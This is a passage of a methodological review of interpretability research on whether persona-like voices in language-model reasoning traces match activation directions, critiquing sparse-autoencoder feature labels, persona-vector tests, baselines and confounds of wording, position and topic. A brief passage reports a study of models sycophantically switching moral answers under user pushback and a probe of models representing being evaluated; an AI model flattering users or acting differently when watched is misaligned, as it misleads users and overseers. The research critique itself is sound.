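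The steering itself might also have added to the count. Kim and colleagues both added the vector and read the features at layer 15, and they do not say whether they removed the vector before reading. If they left it in, it could have activated other features directly. For example, if the direction that detects another feature has a cosine of 0.1 with the vector, and both have length 1, adding 10 units of the vector raises that feature's input by 1 at every token, which might be enough to activate it. The simplest fix would be to run the finished text through the model again without steering and count the features then.

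### What counts as a personality feature?

The categories come from two automatic labelling steps. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of each feature after seeing the text that activates it most, and Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of autoencoder features, provides these descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then scored each description from 0 to 100 for relevance to personality and to expertise, with 50 as the threshold. It saw only the descriptions, not the text they were based on.

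By this method, 17% of the features are about personality and 47% are about expertise. The expertise figure is high because the judge is instructed to count academic disciplines and specialised terms as expertise. For example, "Numeric values and their mathematical operations" counts as expertise.

Kim and colleagues list 16 features in each category that became more active under steering. Thirteen of the 16 expertise features have descriptions about mathematics. These would become more active whenever a model tries more calculations, whether or not a second expert appears in the trace. One of the other three is described as being about alternative medicine, but its activation rate was already 0.30 on arithmetic puzzles without steering, so the description evidently doesn't fit what the feature does there.

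The personality list has bigger problems. Two features appear on both lists, with the same activation rates but different descriptions:

| Feature | Description as personality | Description as expertise | Activation rate, unsteered → +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26139 | Social interaction and community engagement | Integers and their properties | 0.059 → 0.143 |
| 14476 | Emotional or sensational themes in narratives | Quantities and their units | 0.046 → 0.109 |

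The traces are about combining whole numbers, so the mathematical descriptions are much more plausible. Yet the main text lists these two features among the three personality features that steering activated.

The third, feature 21065, is a better example. Its description is "informal expressions of confusion or frustration regarding societal issues", and its rate rose fivefold, from 0.027 to 0.134. Countdown puzzles don't involve societal issues, but the steered trace is full of "Hmm" and "Maybe that's not the way", so the feature may well track informal confusion. This is a real change in the trace's tone, but it could come from one confused speaker as easily as from several.

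A feature for gambling and casinos appears further down the personality list, probably because the judge's examples of personality traits include risk-taking. Other features there concern decision-making, literary analysis and the backgrounds of people in films.

Vague descriptions are common in catalogues like this. In the same dictionary, feature 81's description is about named entities "such as people and places", but the words the feature most strongly promotes as the next token are mostly forms of "again". The description isn't necessarily wrong, because a feature can respond to one thing and promote another. But a judge that sees only the description can't notice the discrepancy.

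The web-text dictionary makes this worse, because its descriptions come from web pages and Kim and colleagues applied them to arithmetic. A feature that picks out character analysis in book reviews may respond to something else in a list of failed sums. Neuronpedia also hosts the version trained only on reasoning traces, for the same model and layer. Repeating the count with that version would be an easy check, but it would not settle what the features mean. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that inserting a few words into unrelated text can activate many supposed reasoning features.

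### Features of the reader, not the writer

The steering experiment compares one small model with itself. To compare reasoning models with ordinary ones, Kim and colleagues also fed traces by DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted its personality and expertise features at layer 16. R1's traces produced substantially higher coverage and entropy than the other models' traces.

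Here Llama-3.1-8B reads text that other models wrote. Its activations depend on the words in R1's trace and on Llama's own training, and the comparison includes none of R1's activations. The script of a play with five characters would presumably activate many personality features in Llama too. Researchers would learn something about the play from this, but not whether the playwright had five separate states of mind while writing it.

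Llama-3.1-8B generated only some of the traces it processed. Because it had no reasoning training, even those traces can't show what happens inside a reasoning model.

Length is a concern in this comparison too. Kim and colleagues report a length control for the steering experiment but not for this one. R1's traces are much longer than V3's. The judge counted an average of 29.7 statements of information per R1 trace and 8.3 per V3 trace. A longer trace gives more features a chance to activate, so coverage could be higher for R1 even if its reasoning were no more varied.

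Gemini, the judge, may have identified varied personalities in R1's traces because its prompt told it to identify perspectives. Llama had no such instructions, yet its features were also more varied on those traces, which makes it less likely that the variety is purely an effect of Gemini's prompt. But both models processed the same text, so their agreement is evidence about the text.

### Do the two kinds of evidence converge?

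Kim and colleagues think that traces with more apparent voices activate more varied features. In their view, the judge finds more diverse personalities and expertise in R1's traces, a reader model's features show the same pattern, and amplifying a conversational feature makes the text more conversational and the features more varied. These methods have different weaknesses, so it would be somewhat surprising if their results all agreed by chance. The steering result is the strongest evidence because it comes from changing the internals of the model that wrote the trace.

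However, they do not test whether, among traces of similar length, those with more perspectives have higher coverage, as they should if apparent voices go with varied features. They also do not report how many perspectives the judge finds in the steered traces, only that perspective shifts and conflicts become more frequent. So a trace that reads as a debate between four people might have no higher coverage than an equally long monologue that tries as many approaches.

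The abstract of Kim and colleagues' paper, largely unchanged in the 2026 ICML version, goes further and describes "broader conflict between heterogeneous personality- and expertise-related features". Coverage and entropy can show that many features were active, but not that any of them opposed one another.

They can't detect separate voices either, because they pool the whole trace. Suppose we split two traces in half, and both use the same four features, A to D.

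| | First half | Second half | Coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace with two distinct voices | A and B | C and D | 4 | 1.39 |
| Trace with one mixed voice | A, B, C and D | A, B, C and D | 4 | 1.39 |

If the features within each half are equally active, the two traces have identical scores, even though only the first has segments that a probe could separate. The opposite error is also possible. A critic and a planner could activate the same features at very different strengths, and coverage would not reflect the difference because it only measures whether a feature was active at all.

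The feature analysis therefore supports only the claim that moving a model's activations along one direction can make its reasoning sound more conversational, help it reach the right answer more often, and increase the number of features active over the whole trace. The analysis doesn't address whether a segment's persona can be read from its activations, whether a persona's direction matches the traits the judge gave it, or whether a persona that reappears later has the same direction.

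Kim and colleagues used a judge to divide traces into turns and assign each turn to a perspective. They could have done the same with traces from the 8-billion-parameter model, whose activations they could record, and checked whether two turns from the same perspective share more features than two turns from different perspectives. Neither the main text nor the methods include this comparison.

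## Do segments labelled with a persona line up with that persona's direction?

Kim and colleagues pooled the features of each whole trace, so their analysis couldn't connect a particular voice with particular activations. Herrmann and colleagues had a judge model name the persona in each paragraph of a trace. They then projected that paragraph's activations onto each persona's direction and checked how high the named persona ranked. This is the most direct published test of whether inferred personas match directions, although its personas are activities, not characters.

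### The eight personas and their vectors

Schoenfeld's theory of problem solving began with six kinds of episode, and monitoring was added later as a seventh. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* added an eighth, answering, because models have to present a final solution in a set format. Herrmann and colleagues turned each kind of episode into a persona.

| Persona | Episode | What it does |
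|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Read | Restates the problem |
| Analyst | Analyse | Finds structure, constraints and relevant concepts |
| Planner | Plan | Outlines an approach |
| Solver | Implement | Carries out calculations or logical steps |
| Explorer | Explore | Tries out alternative ideas |
| Verifier | Verify | Checks results |
| Monitor | Monitor | Tracks progress and notices confusion |
| Arbiter | Answer | Commits to a final answer |

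Each persona has one system prompt that calls for it and one that suppresses it. For the planner, these are "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline". Each persona vector comes from 2,000 responses generated with such a pair, using only the answer's tokens when the model wrote a trace first.

They did this for three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, and for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has had no reasoning training.

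### Are there really eight directions?

The average distance between two persona vectors (one minus the absolute cosine) and the effective rank of the whole set differ a good deal between models:

| Model | Effective rank (out of 8) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 3.74 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2.83 | 0.52 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2.68 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 1.85 | 0.45 |

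An effective rank below three seems to suggest that eight personas are really two or three. But the way Herrmann and colleagues built the vectors could produce the same number. Suppose each of eight vectors consists of one unit along a direction that all of them share and one unit along a perpendicular direction of its own. The total squared length is 16. The axis along which the vectors mostly point takes 9/16 of it, and seven further axes take 1/16 each, so

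effective rank = 1 / [(9/16)² + 7 × (1/16)²] = 256/88 ≈ 2.9

Any two of these vectors have a cosine of 0.5, so the average distance is 0.5. Both figures are close to those of the distilled DeepSeek model, even though every persona in the example has its own direction.

The prompt template could plausibly produce such a shared component. One prompt in the planner's pair assigns a role and the other forbids something. If the other pairs follow the same pattern, every vector may partly represent the difference between playing a role and obeying a prohibition. Herrmann and colleagues also consider, as explanations, overlap in the meanings of the roles and a real low-dimensional structure in how models reason. Subtracting the average of the eight vectors before calculating the rank would be an easy check, and in the example it would raise the effective rank from 2.9 to 7.

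A shared component does not necessarily distort a comparison between personas. If all eight vectors have the same length and contain the same amount of that component, it adds the same number to all eight projections and leaves their order unchanged.

### How the match is scored

The test used 2,660 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 190 from each of its 14 subject areas. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, gave every paragraph of every response one of the eight labels. Separately, Herrmann and colleagues averaged the projection onto each persona vector over each paragraph's tokens, then ranked the personas from highest average to lowest.

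Before ranking, they whitened the projections with the Mahalanobis transform, which rescales the activation space so that activations vary equally in every direction. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the planner's direction and 1 along the verifier's. A paragraph that is 5 above average for the planner and 2 above average for the verifier has a higher raw score for the planner. But 5 is only half a standard deviation for the planner, while 2 is two standard deviations for the verifier, so the verifier ranks first after whitening. Without this step, personas whose directions vary a lot would usually rank at the top and bottom.

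The final score is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. If the judge's label has the highest projection, the paragraph scores 1. If it comes second, the paragraph scores 1/2, and so on down to 1/8. For example, if the judge labels a paragraph "verifier" and the highest projections are solver 1.9, verifier 1.4 and analyst 0.8, the label comes second and the paragraph scores 1/2. If the labels of two more paragraphs come first and fourth, the MRR for all three is (1/2 + 1 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58.

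A random order puts the label in each of the eight places equally often, so it scores

(1/8) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 2.72/8 ≈ 0.34

A baseline that is harder to beat ranks the labels in the same order for every paragraph, from most to least common. It doesn't use the text or the activations, but it can do well because some activities are much more common than others. On competition mathematics in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy*, DeepSeek-R1 spent 36% of its tokens implementing, 31% analysing, 10% verifying and less than 10% on each of the other five activities. If the labels were split across paragraphs in the same proportions, the fixed order would score 0.36 + 0.31/2 + 0.10/3 + …, or about 0.60.

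### The result

| Model | Persona projections | Frequency order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The projections beat a random order in all four models, though only by 0.01 in Qwen, and beat the frequency order in two. Reciprocal ranks vary by perhaps 0.35 between paragraphs, so the standard error is about 0.007 even if each of the 2,660 questions counts as only one independent observation. The gain of 0.05 in Phi-4-reasoning is therefore probably not due to chance, but the gain of 0.01 in the distilled DeepSeek model could be. Herrmann and colleagues call the agreement weak overall and consider the correspondence between text and activations only partially supported.

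The timelines show a similar pattern. In the judge's labels, the interpreter dominates the opening of a response and the arbiter the end, with the explorer and solver prominent in between for the reasoning models. Average projections follow roughly the same course but change more smoothly and differ less between models. The judge labelled almost none of Qwen's text as exploring, yet Qwen's activations projected onto the explorer direction about as strongly as the reasoning models' did. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that Qwen might be exploring without writing it down, or that the explorer vector might not be very specific to exploring. The second explanation looks more likely for Qwen, because its MRR is close to that of a random order.

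The frequency order has an advantage over the persona vectors because it comes from how common each persona is in the judge's labels, while the vectors come from other material. Calculating the MRR separately for each label and then averaging the eight results would remove this advantage. The frequency order would then score 0.34, the same as a random order, because each label has a fixed rank and the reciprocals of ranks one to eight average 0.34. A persona vector that picks out the few monitoring paragraphs would also count as much as one that picks out the many solving paragraphs.

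### Could the test have missed a real match?

A paragraph often contains more than one activity. In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, annotators found cases of "Plan during Verify", where a model that is checking its answer first plans how to check it. They solved this by using three broad labels for paragraphs and seven finer ones for sentences. Herrmann and colleagues use the fine labels on whole paragraphs. If a paragraph plans a check, carries it out and confirms the result, all three personas may rightly have high projections, but the judge can name only one. If that persona has the third-highest projection, the paragraph scores 0.33.

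The labels may also be wrong. *Understanding the Thinking Process* tested three judge models on assigning one of three labels to paragraphs. With a basic prompt, the judges agreed with human annotators only 39% to 46% of the time. A detailed guidebook raised agreement to between 66% and 74%. Those were different judges with a different task, but Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that their own judge's labels still need checking against human ones. Random mislabelling biases the comparison against the persona vectors, because it lowers the score of the projections but not that of the frequency order, as long as each label stays as common as before.

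The low scores may also be partly due to taking the vectors from answer tokens, since a planner's finished answer may look quite different from planning in the middle of a trace. But Qwen's results make this a less likely explanation for the low scores as a whole. Qwen writes no separate trace, so its vectors come from the same kind of text as the paragraphs they were tested on, and it still scored the worst of the four.

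The choice of layer might explain more. Herrmann and colleagues chose a layer and a steering strength for each model by steering with four vectors: solver, ethical, creativity and agreeableness. A judge rated how strongly the trait appeared and how coherent the text was. The search was a leftover from an earlier phase of the project, and only the solver is among the eight final personas. It selected these layers:

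| Model | Selected layer | Projections minus frequency order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0 | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23 | +0.01 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 9 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 31 | −0.04 |

In a Llama model of this size, layer 0 is the first layer and layer 31 is the last. If the team also measured the projections at these layers, as their configuration suggests, the two models that failed to beat the frequency order are the two measured at the first or last layer. At layer 0 a model has done almost no processing, so an activation there mostly reflects the current word. Steering at layer 0 can still work well, because every later layer then processes the change. The best layer for steering a model towards a persona may therefore be a bad layer for detecting it. Four models are too few to show that the layer made the difference, but repeating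 the ranking at several middle layers would take little compute and could change the result considerably.

### Could the test have overstated the match?

Almost any solution starts with reading the problem and ends with answering it. A direction that tracked only position in the trace could therefore rank the interpreter highest in the first paragraph and the arbiter highest in the last, without representing reading or answering.

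Models' activations carry information about position in the reasoning trace. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found that a linear probe could identify the first step of a solution with over 99% accuracy at every layer. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) divided traces into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from. The probes could do this, though less well in longer traces.

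A clock alone could produce a gain as large as the best one in the test. Take a response with twenty paragraphs, of which the first is labelled "interpreter" and the last "arbiter". Suppose these personas are fifth and sixth in the frequency order, so the two paragraphs score 1/5 and 1/6. A projection that moves each of them to first place at the right moment, and otherwise repeats the frequency order, raises the average by

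[(1 − 1/5) + (1 − 1/6)] / 20 ≈ 0.08

The gain in Phi-4-reasoning was 0.05. A better baseline would rank the personas by frequency separately for each part of the response, with the interpreter near the top at the beginning and the arbiter near the top at the end. To beat this baseline, the persona vectors would have to distinguish a checking paragraph from a solving paragraph when both come halfway through.

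### Do the projections predict right answers?

Herrmann and colleagues also tested whether the projections could predict whether the answer was correct. They summarised each response by its average projections in each paragraph, its projections at the final token, how much each projection varied, and how long each persona was dominant. They then fitted a logistic regression to these measures, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero so that the remaining ones are easy to interpret.

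For comparison, they calculated the same kind of summary using random vectors instead of the persona vectors. Another comparison used the activation at the response's last token, compressed to fewer dimensions. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Random vectors | Persona vectors | Last-token activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
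| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The persona vectors predict only slightly better than the random vectors in the three reasoning models. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the persona vectors do not clearly outperform the random ones and that the predictions cannot be attributed to the personas' meaning. In their view, the advantage of persona vectors is that a person can interpret the fitted weights.

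Even the small lead over random vectors may have nothing to do with personas. A persona vector is a difference between real activations, so it tends to lie in directions along which activations vary. A random vector is spread over thousands of dimensions, and activations hardly vary along many of them. Vectors made from differences between randomly chosen groups of responses would be a stricter comparison.

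In the distilled DeepSeek model, the largest weight by far is −0.74, for the monitor's projection at the final token. Herrmann and colleagues interpret this to mean that a model still monitoring its reasoning at the end tends to be wrong. In Phi-4-reasoning, a higher final projection for the analyst lowers the predicted chance of a correct answer, while a higher one for the arbiter raises it.

A limit on length could produce the same pattern. The team capped each sequence at 3,072 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning averaged almost 10,000 tokens on competition mathematics in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy*. MMLU-Pro questions are often easier, but some traces probably reached the cap. A trace cut off there usually has no answer and counts as wrong. Its last token will look like monitoring or analysing because the model was still reasoning.

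This would explain why random vectors predict so well, because almost any summary of the activations could show whether a response had finished. It also fits the differences between models. Qwen, which writes short responses, had the highest accuracy of the four at 62.1%, and its correct answers were the hardest to predict. None of the five largest weights for Qwen involves the final token. Restricting the analysis to responses that finished would show how much predictive power remains.

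### Steering one paragraph at a time

In the last part of the study, Herrmann and colleagues used the regression to steer the model. They took the five paragraph features with the largest weights and, in those paragraphs, added the persona's vector if its weight was positive and subtracted it if negative. A program counted paragraph breaks as the model wrote and switched the steering on and off. They tested each model on 504 new questions.

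Accuracy rose from 62.3% to 64.5% in the distilled DeepSeek model and from 63.3% to 64.1% in Qwen. It also rose in Nemotron, but fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning.

The study gives no significance estimates, but we can estimate the sampling error. If the steered and unsteered runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* questions would be

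√[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

With *n* = 504 and accuracies around 60%, the standard error of a change in accuracy is about 3 percentage points, so a change of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. The gains in DeepSeek and Qwen, 11 and 4 extra correct answers, are well below that. Phi-4-reasoning got about 73 fewer answers correct, a fall of almost five standard errors.

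Both runs used the same questions, which can make the true error smaller. The error then depends on how many answers switched between right and wrong. If 30 switched, the standard error is √30 ≈ 5.5, so a net gain of 11 is two standard errors. Steering that alters a whole trace could easily switch more than 30 of the 504 answers, which would put the gain below two standard errors.

So the only clear effect of steering is harmful. Herrmann and colleagues suggest checking whether steering made Phi-4-reasoning's text incoherent or activated personas at the wrong time, and choosing the layer and strength again with the right personas.

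In one published example, a vector did have the effect its name suggests. When the team steered the distilled DeepSeek model towards the arbiter in its fourth paragraph, the model committed to a solution and stopped reasoning. But with a cap on length, steering a model to finish early could raise accuracy simply because it gives more answers before the cut-off.

### What other tests of segments add

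Activations do contain information about activities, despite the weak match. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes to recognise reasoning operations, such as extracting information, decomposing the problem and giving the final answer, from activations averaged over each passage. The probes outperformed a predictor that used only the passage's position, for every operation in all three models tested. The operations also remained distinguishable among passages from the same fifth of a trace.

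*ROM* (2026), a paper on stopping models from overthinking, reports a similar result for the boundaries between successive solutions in a trace. Its probes were about 85% accurate with controls for position and wording, compared with 63% for a classifier that used only words and word pairs.

These probes were trained on labelled passages of traces, so they could use any feature that separates the labels. The persona vectors of Herrmann and colleagues were derived from prompted answers and applied to traces without adjustment. Planning passages may therefore have recognisable activations even if the vector for "respond like a strategic planner" points in a different direction. A probe trained in the same models and at the same layers on the judge's paragraph labels would show how much the persona vectors miss.

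*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* worked in the reverse order, from activations to labels. It trained small sparse autoencoders, with 5 to 50 features, on the average activation of each sentence in reasoning traces, allowing at most three features per sentence. With so few features, an autoencoder can capture only the broadest differences between sentences. A language model then named what the sentences in each group had in common.

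For one model, a person also named the 15 groups without seeing the language model's names. Eight names matched fully, six partly and one not at all. Where the names differed, the person tended to name the subject matter, such as calculating physical properties, while the language model tended to name the type of reasoning, such as applying known formulas. Retraining the autoencoder from different random starting points produced largely the same groups, with 93% of features matching between runs.

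The groups have names such as "Performing Calculation Steps", "Problem Decomposition", "Answer Declaration" and "Meta-Cognitive Check-ins". These resemble the solver, planner, arbiter and monitor, which supports the idea that activities are a major source of variation in a trace's activations. None of the most frequently used groups has a name that sounds like a personality. However, the names came from a prompt for the "cognitive function" of the sentences, so a group of sentences with a grumpy tone would probably still have been named for their function.

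The same paper warns against reading too much into angles. The directions for different groups were almost parallel, with cosines near 1, yet language models could sort sentences into the groups with some success. The groups' sentence averages may have a lot in common, so that the differences between groups make up only a small part of each direction. Small distances between persona vectors could hide real distinctions in the same way.

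### The personalities are still untested

Herrmann and colleagues built their verifier vector from prompts about checking, so even a perfect match would show only that the model represents checking while it checks. Testing Kim and colleagues' personality scores would require a direction for agreeableness. The Critical Verifier's segments should project lower on that direction than the Planner/Executor's.

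Herrmann and colleagues could almost have done this. They had vectors for creativity and agreeableness, which they used when choosing layers, but they compared vectors with paragraph labels only for the eight activities.

The closest published test with personalities uses advice written by people. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), the chat model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct processed 1,652 replies to requests for advice, each labelled with a persona such as Technician, Stoic, Doomer, Healer or Enabler. The study grouped the model's activations by label and projected them onto 275 role directions and seven trait directions, built with the methods of Lu et al. and Chen et al.

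Many of the results match the labels well. Technicians projected towards "mathematician" and "statistician", and Doomers towards "narcissist" and "provocateur". Healers scored low on the impolite and apathetic directions, Enablers scored high on the sycophantic and optimistic ones, and Doomers were more impolite and apathetic than Stoics. So directions built from prompted answers can reflect the personality of text the model didn't write and wasn't prompted to imitate.

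The study describes these results as exploratory, not as evidence of natural clusters. They also come from a reader model, and a reply full of numbers might project towards "statistician" just because of the numbers. But the procedure would transfer easily to a reasoning model's own traces, with Kim and colleagues' perspectives replacing the advice personas.

Even if the voices do have personality directions, they could be separate characters or variations on the assistant. Work on dialogue offers a way to distinguish these possibilities. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare a model answering as the Assistant, playing an assigned role, and writing a character in a story. Role-played personas kept a core of features associated with the Assistant, but story characters did not. The role-played personas diverged from the Assistant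 gradually across layers, mainly in behaviour and style.

A critic in a reasoning trace would resemble the Assistant playing a part if it kept the Assistant's core features, and a character in a story if those features faded whenever it spoke. Danilov and colleagues took their features from turn boundaries and pronouns. A trace has no marked turns, but most traces use "I" and "we" often, so researchers could look for the same features at those words.

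## What else could make the segments look separate, and which controls rule it out?

A probe or a persona vector can separate a critic's segments from a planner's for reasons unrelated to character. The critic may use different words, work on a different part of the problem, or appear later in the trace. If there are too few segments, a probe can also separate them by chance.

### Wording

Words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" often mark where a trace changes approach, according to *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025). Judge models rely on the same words, so a direction that only detects them will tend to match the judge's labels.

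Ma and colleagues measured how often this happens with sparse autoencoder features that seem to represent reasoning. They sampled 1,000 short texts from a set of reasoning traces and 1,000 from general web text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between a feature's average activations in the two samples divided by the pooled standard deviation, and took the top 100 as candidate reasoning features. They repeated this in 22 configurations across six models, varying the layer, the set of traces and the ranking method.

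For each candidate reasoning feature, a few of the tokens that activated it most were inserted into web text, typically three in a passage of 64 tokens. A feature for reasoning should barely respond to these insertions. But in the 14 main configurations, they raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates by at least 0.2 standard deviations, depending on the configuration. In the other eight, the range was 43% to 96%.

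A rise of 0.2 is small, so these figures include features that the inserted words only partly explain. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the figures range from 23% to 66% in the main configurations. For the distilled R1 model, the only reasoning model of the six, the figure was 46% with one set of traces and 25% with the other.

Gemini 3 Pro examined 248 candidate features that did not respond to the insertions, all from the main configurations. It generated a hypothesis about what each feature detects, then wrote passages without reasoning that should activate the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. A passage counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini found counterexamples for all 248 features and classified none as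 a genuine reasoning feature.

One feature in Gemma-3-4B activated on "First, I should consider the importance of consistency", a sentence that a judge might attribute to a planner. It also activated on a passage in which someone "first comprehensively filtered the water supply", but not on a paraphrase that solved a subtraction problem without the words "I" and "first".

The test was demanding because Gemini could write up to 50 paraphrases per feature and normally stopped once it had three successes of each kind. A feature that survived 90% of paraphrases would have an 89% chance of failing at least three out of 50. But the search usually ended within two rounds, or ten paraphrases, so most features failed on much more than 10% of paraphrases.

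The paraphrases would be less suitable for testing personas because many of them turned first-person planning into impersonal prose, which would remove a speaker's character along with the wording. A better paraphrase would change the words but keep the attitude, for example by turning "Wait, that's wrong" into "This result doesn't hold up". Researchers could also add "Wait" to the start of a planner's segments. If those segments then project like a critic's, the direction mostly detects the word.

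### Why sparse features favour cues

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why autoencoders pick up such words. They treat a reasoning activation as the sum of a fixed cue, such as the effect of the word "wait", and content that varies from passage to passage. The cue has size *a* and lies along a single direction, while the content has a typical size of *b* and is spread evenly over *m* other directions.

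The training penalty on total feature strength has a weight of λ. Under this penalty, the best code reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets those below λ/2 to zero. The cue loses λ/2 only once. The varied content consists of many small parts, most of which vanish. The expected squared length that survives is at most

*b*² × √(2/π) × exp(−*u*²/2) / *u*, where *u* = λ√*m* / (2*b*)

If *a* and *b* are both 1, λ is 0.4 and *m* is 100, then *u* is 2 and at most about 5% of the varied content remains. The cue's length shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so 64% of its squared length remains. With 400 directions instead of 100, less than 0.01% of the varied content remains.

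The theorem assumes a perfect dictionary and purely random variation, so it doesn't establish how strong the bias is in a real autoencoder, but the bias could plausibly affect personas. If a critic persona raises many different objections and begins most of them with "But", the autoencoder would keep a feature for "But". A difference in means has a similar weakness even without a sparsity penalty, because averaging over many segments partly cancels varied content but not a repeated word.

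Ma and colleagues tested features one at a time. A persona could still exist as a pattern across many features, none of which would pass their test alone.

### Controls for wording

The simplest control is a classifier that sees only word counts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applied one to 400 prompts used to study whether models represent being evaluated. The classifier separated evaluation prompts from ordinary requests with an AUC of 0.993, so a direction that also separates them well is weak evidence that the model represents evaluation. Similarly, if word counts separate critic segments from planner segments equally well, a direction that separates those segments is weak evidence that the model represents personas.

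Researchers can also delete opening words such as "Wait" from the text and run the edited trace through the model again. Leaving the activation at "Wait" out of a segment's average isn't enough, because attention can carry information about the word to later tokens.

A third option is to compare only segments that open with the same word. This is possible because the same word can serve different purposes. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts occurrences of "wait" by whether they come before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. Those before the jump tend to reconsider or extend the reasoning, while those after it tend to double-check or restate. If a direction separates a critic's "Wait" segments from a planner's "Wait" segments, the opening word can't be the reason.

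### Position and topic

The planner persona usually appears early in a trace and the critic persona late. Suppose a model has no persona representations, and the projection of its activations onto some direction depends only on position, with a value of 2 in the first half of a trace and 6 in the second.

| | Segments in the first half | Segments in the second half | Average projection |
|---|---|---|---|
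| Planner | 80 | 20 | 2.8 |
| Critic | 20 | 80 | 5.2 |

The averages look clearly different. A rule that labels every segment above 4 as "critic" is right for 160 of the 200 segments (80%). It will do equally well on new problems if the voices appear in their usual places, so testing on held-out problems doesn't reveal the mistake.

Comparing the two voices within each half controls for position. Both have a projection of 2 in the first half and 6 in the second, so the difference between them disappears. Each half must also contain equal numbers of segments from each voice. Otherwise, the rule would still be 80% accurate within each half, because one voice has 80% of the segments there. With 20 segments from each voice in each half, its accuracy falls to 50%.

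Real traces need narrower bands because position still varies within each half. *The Value Axis* (2026) studies a direction representing whether a model is on the right track. It compares attempts at competition problems that include backtracking with attempts that don't, using bands of 500 tokens.

A probe can also score well by detecting the subject of a problem. In *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, the blogger haliseker gave two distilled R1 models 52 moral dilemmas, disagreed with their answers and asked again. A probe on the activations predicted whether a model would switch sides with an AUC of 0.788. Predicting from the dilemma alone gave an AUC of 0.783, because some dilemmas produced many more switches than others.

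The fix was to centre the activations by subtracting each dilemma's average activation from all the activations for that dilemma. If one dilemma's activations average 10 along a direction and another's average 2, both average 0 after centring, so a probe can't use that difference to tell the dilemmas apart. After centring, the linear probe's AUC fell to 0.54. This was one informal test of sycophancy, not of personas, but a persona probe could likewise learn to tell tasks apart instead of personas if judges find critics mainly in algebra problems and planners mainly in writing tasks.

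Centring activations within each problem doesn't remove differences in subject between segments of the same trace. If the critic always checks algebra while the planner discusses the question as a whole, a probe can tell them apart by detecting algebra. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare segments from different personas that deal with the same equation or perform the same activity.

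If the planner appears only at the beginning of the traces and the critic only at the end, there are no planner and critic segments at similar positions to compare, and no statistical adjustment can separate persona from position. Researchers would then need to generate new traces in which the two overlap more, for instance by asking the model to criticise the question before solving it.

### Too many dimensions

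Suppose researchers have 150 segments from a critic and 150 from a planner, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe has one weight for each number, so requiring it to output exactly +1 for every critic segment and −1 for every planner segment gives 300 equations with 4,096 unknowns. As long as no activation is a linear combination of the others, these equations have a solution for any labels, even random ones.

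For example, suppose three segments have the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). If their labels are +1, −1 and +1, the weights (1, −1, 1) reproduce them. If the third label changes to −1, the weights (1, −1, −1) work instead. Some set of weights reproduces each of the eight possible labellings, so perfect separation is not evidence that the labels reflect a real difference between these segments.

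The probe therefore has to work on segments from problems it wasn't trained on. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* keeps all the data from a trace on the same side of the train-test split, which prevents a probe from recognising a trace it was trained on. But it samples four traces per problem, so a persona test would also need to keep all traces on the same problem together.

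A small test set can make the segments look separate by chance. With 60 test segments and two equally common personas, random guessing has an expected accuracy of 50% with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60% could plausibly be due to chance.

Shuffled labels give a better idea of what chance can produce. Researchers assign the persona labels to segments at random, repeat the whole analysis, and record the score. After *N* shuffles, of which *k* score at least as well as the real labels, the *p*-value is

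*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*N* + 1)

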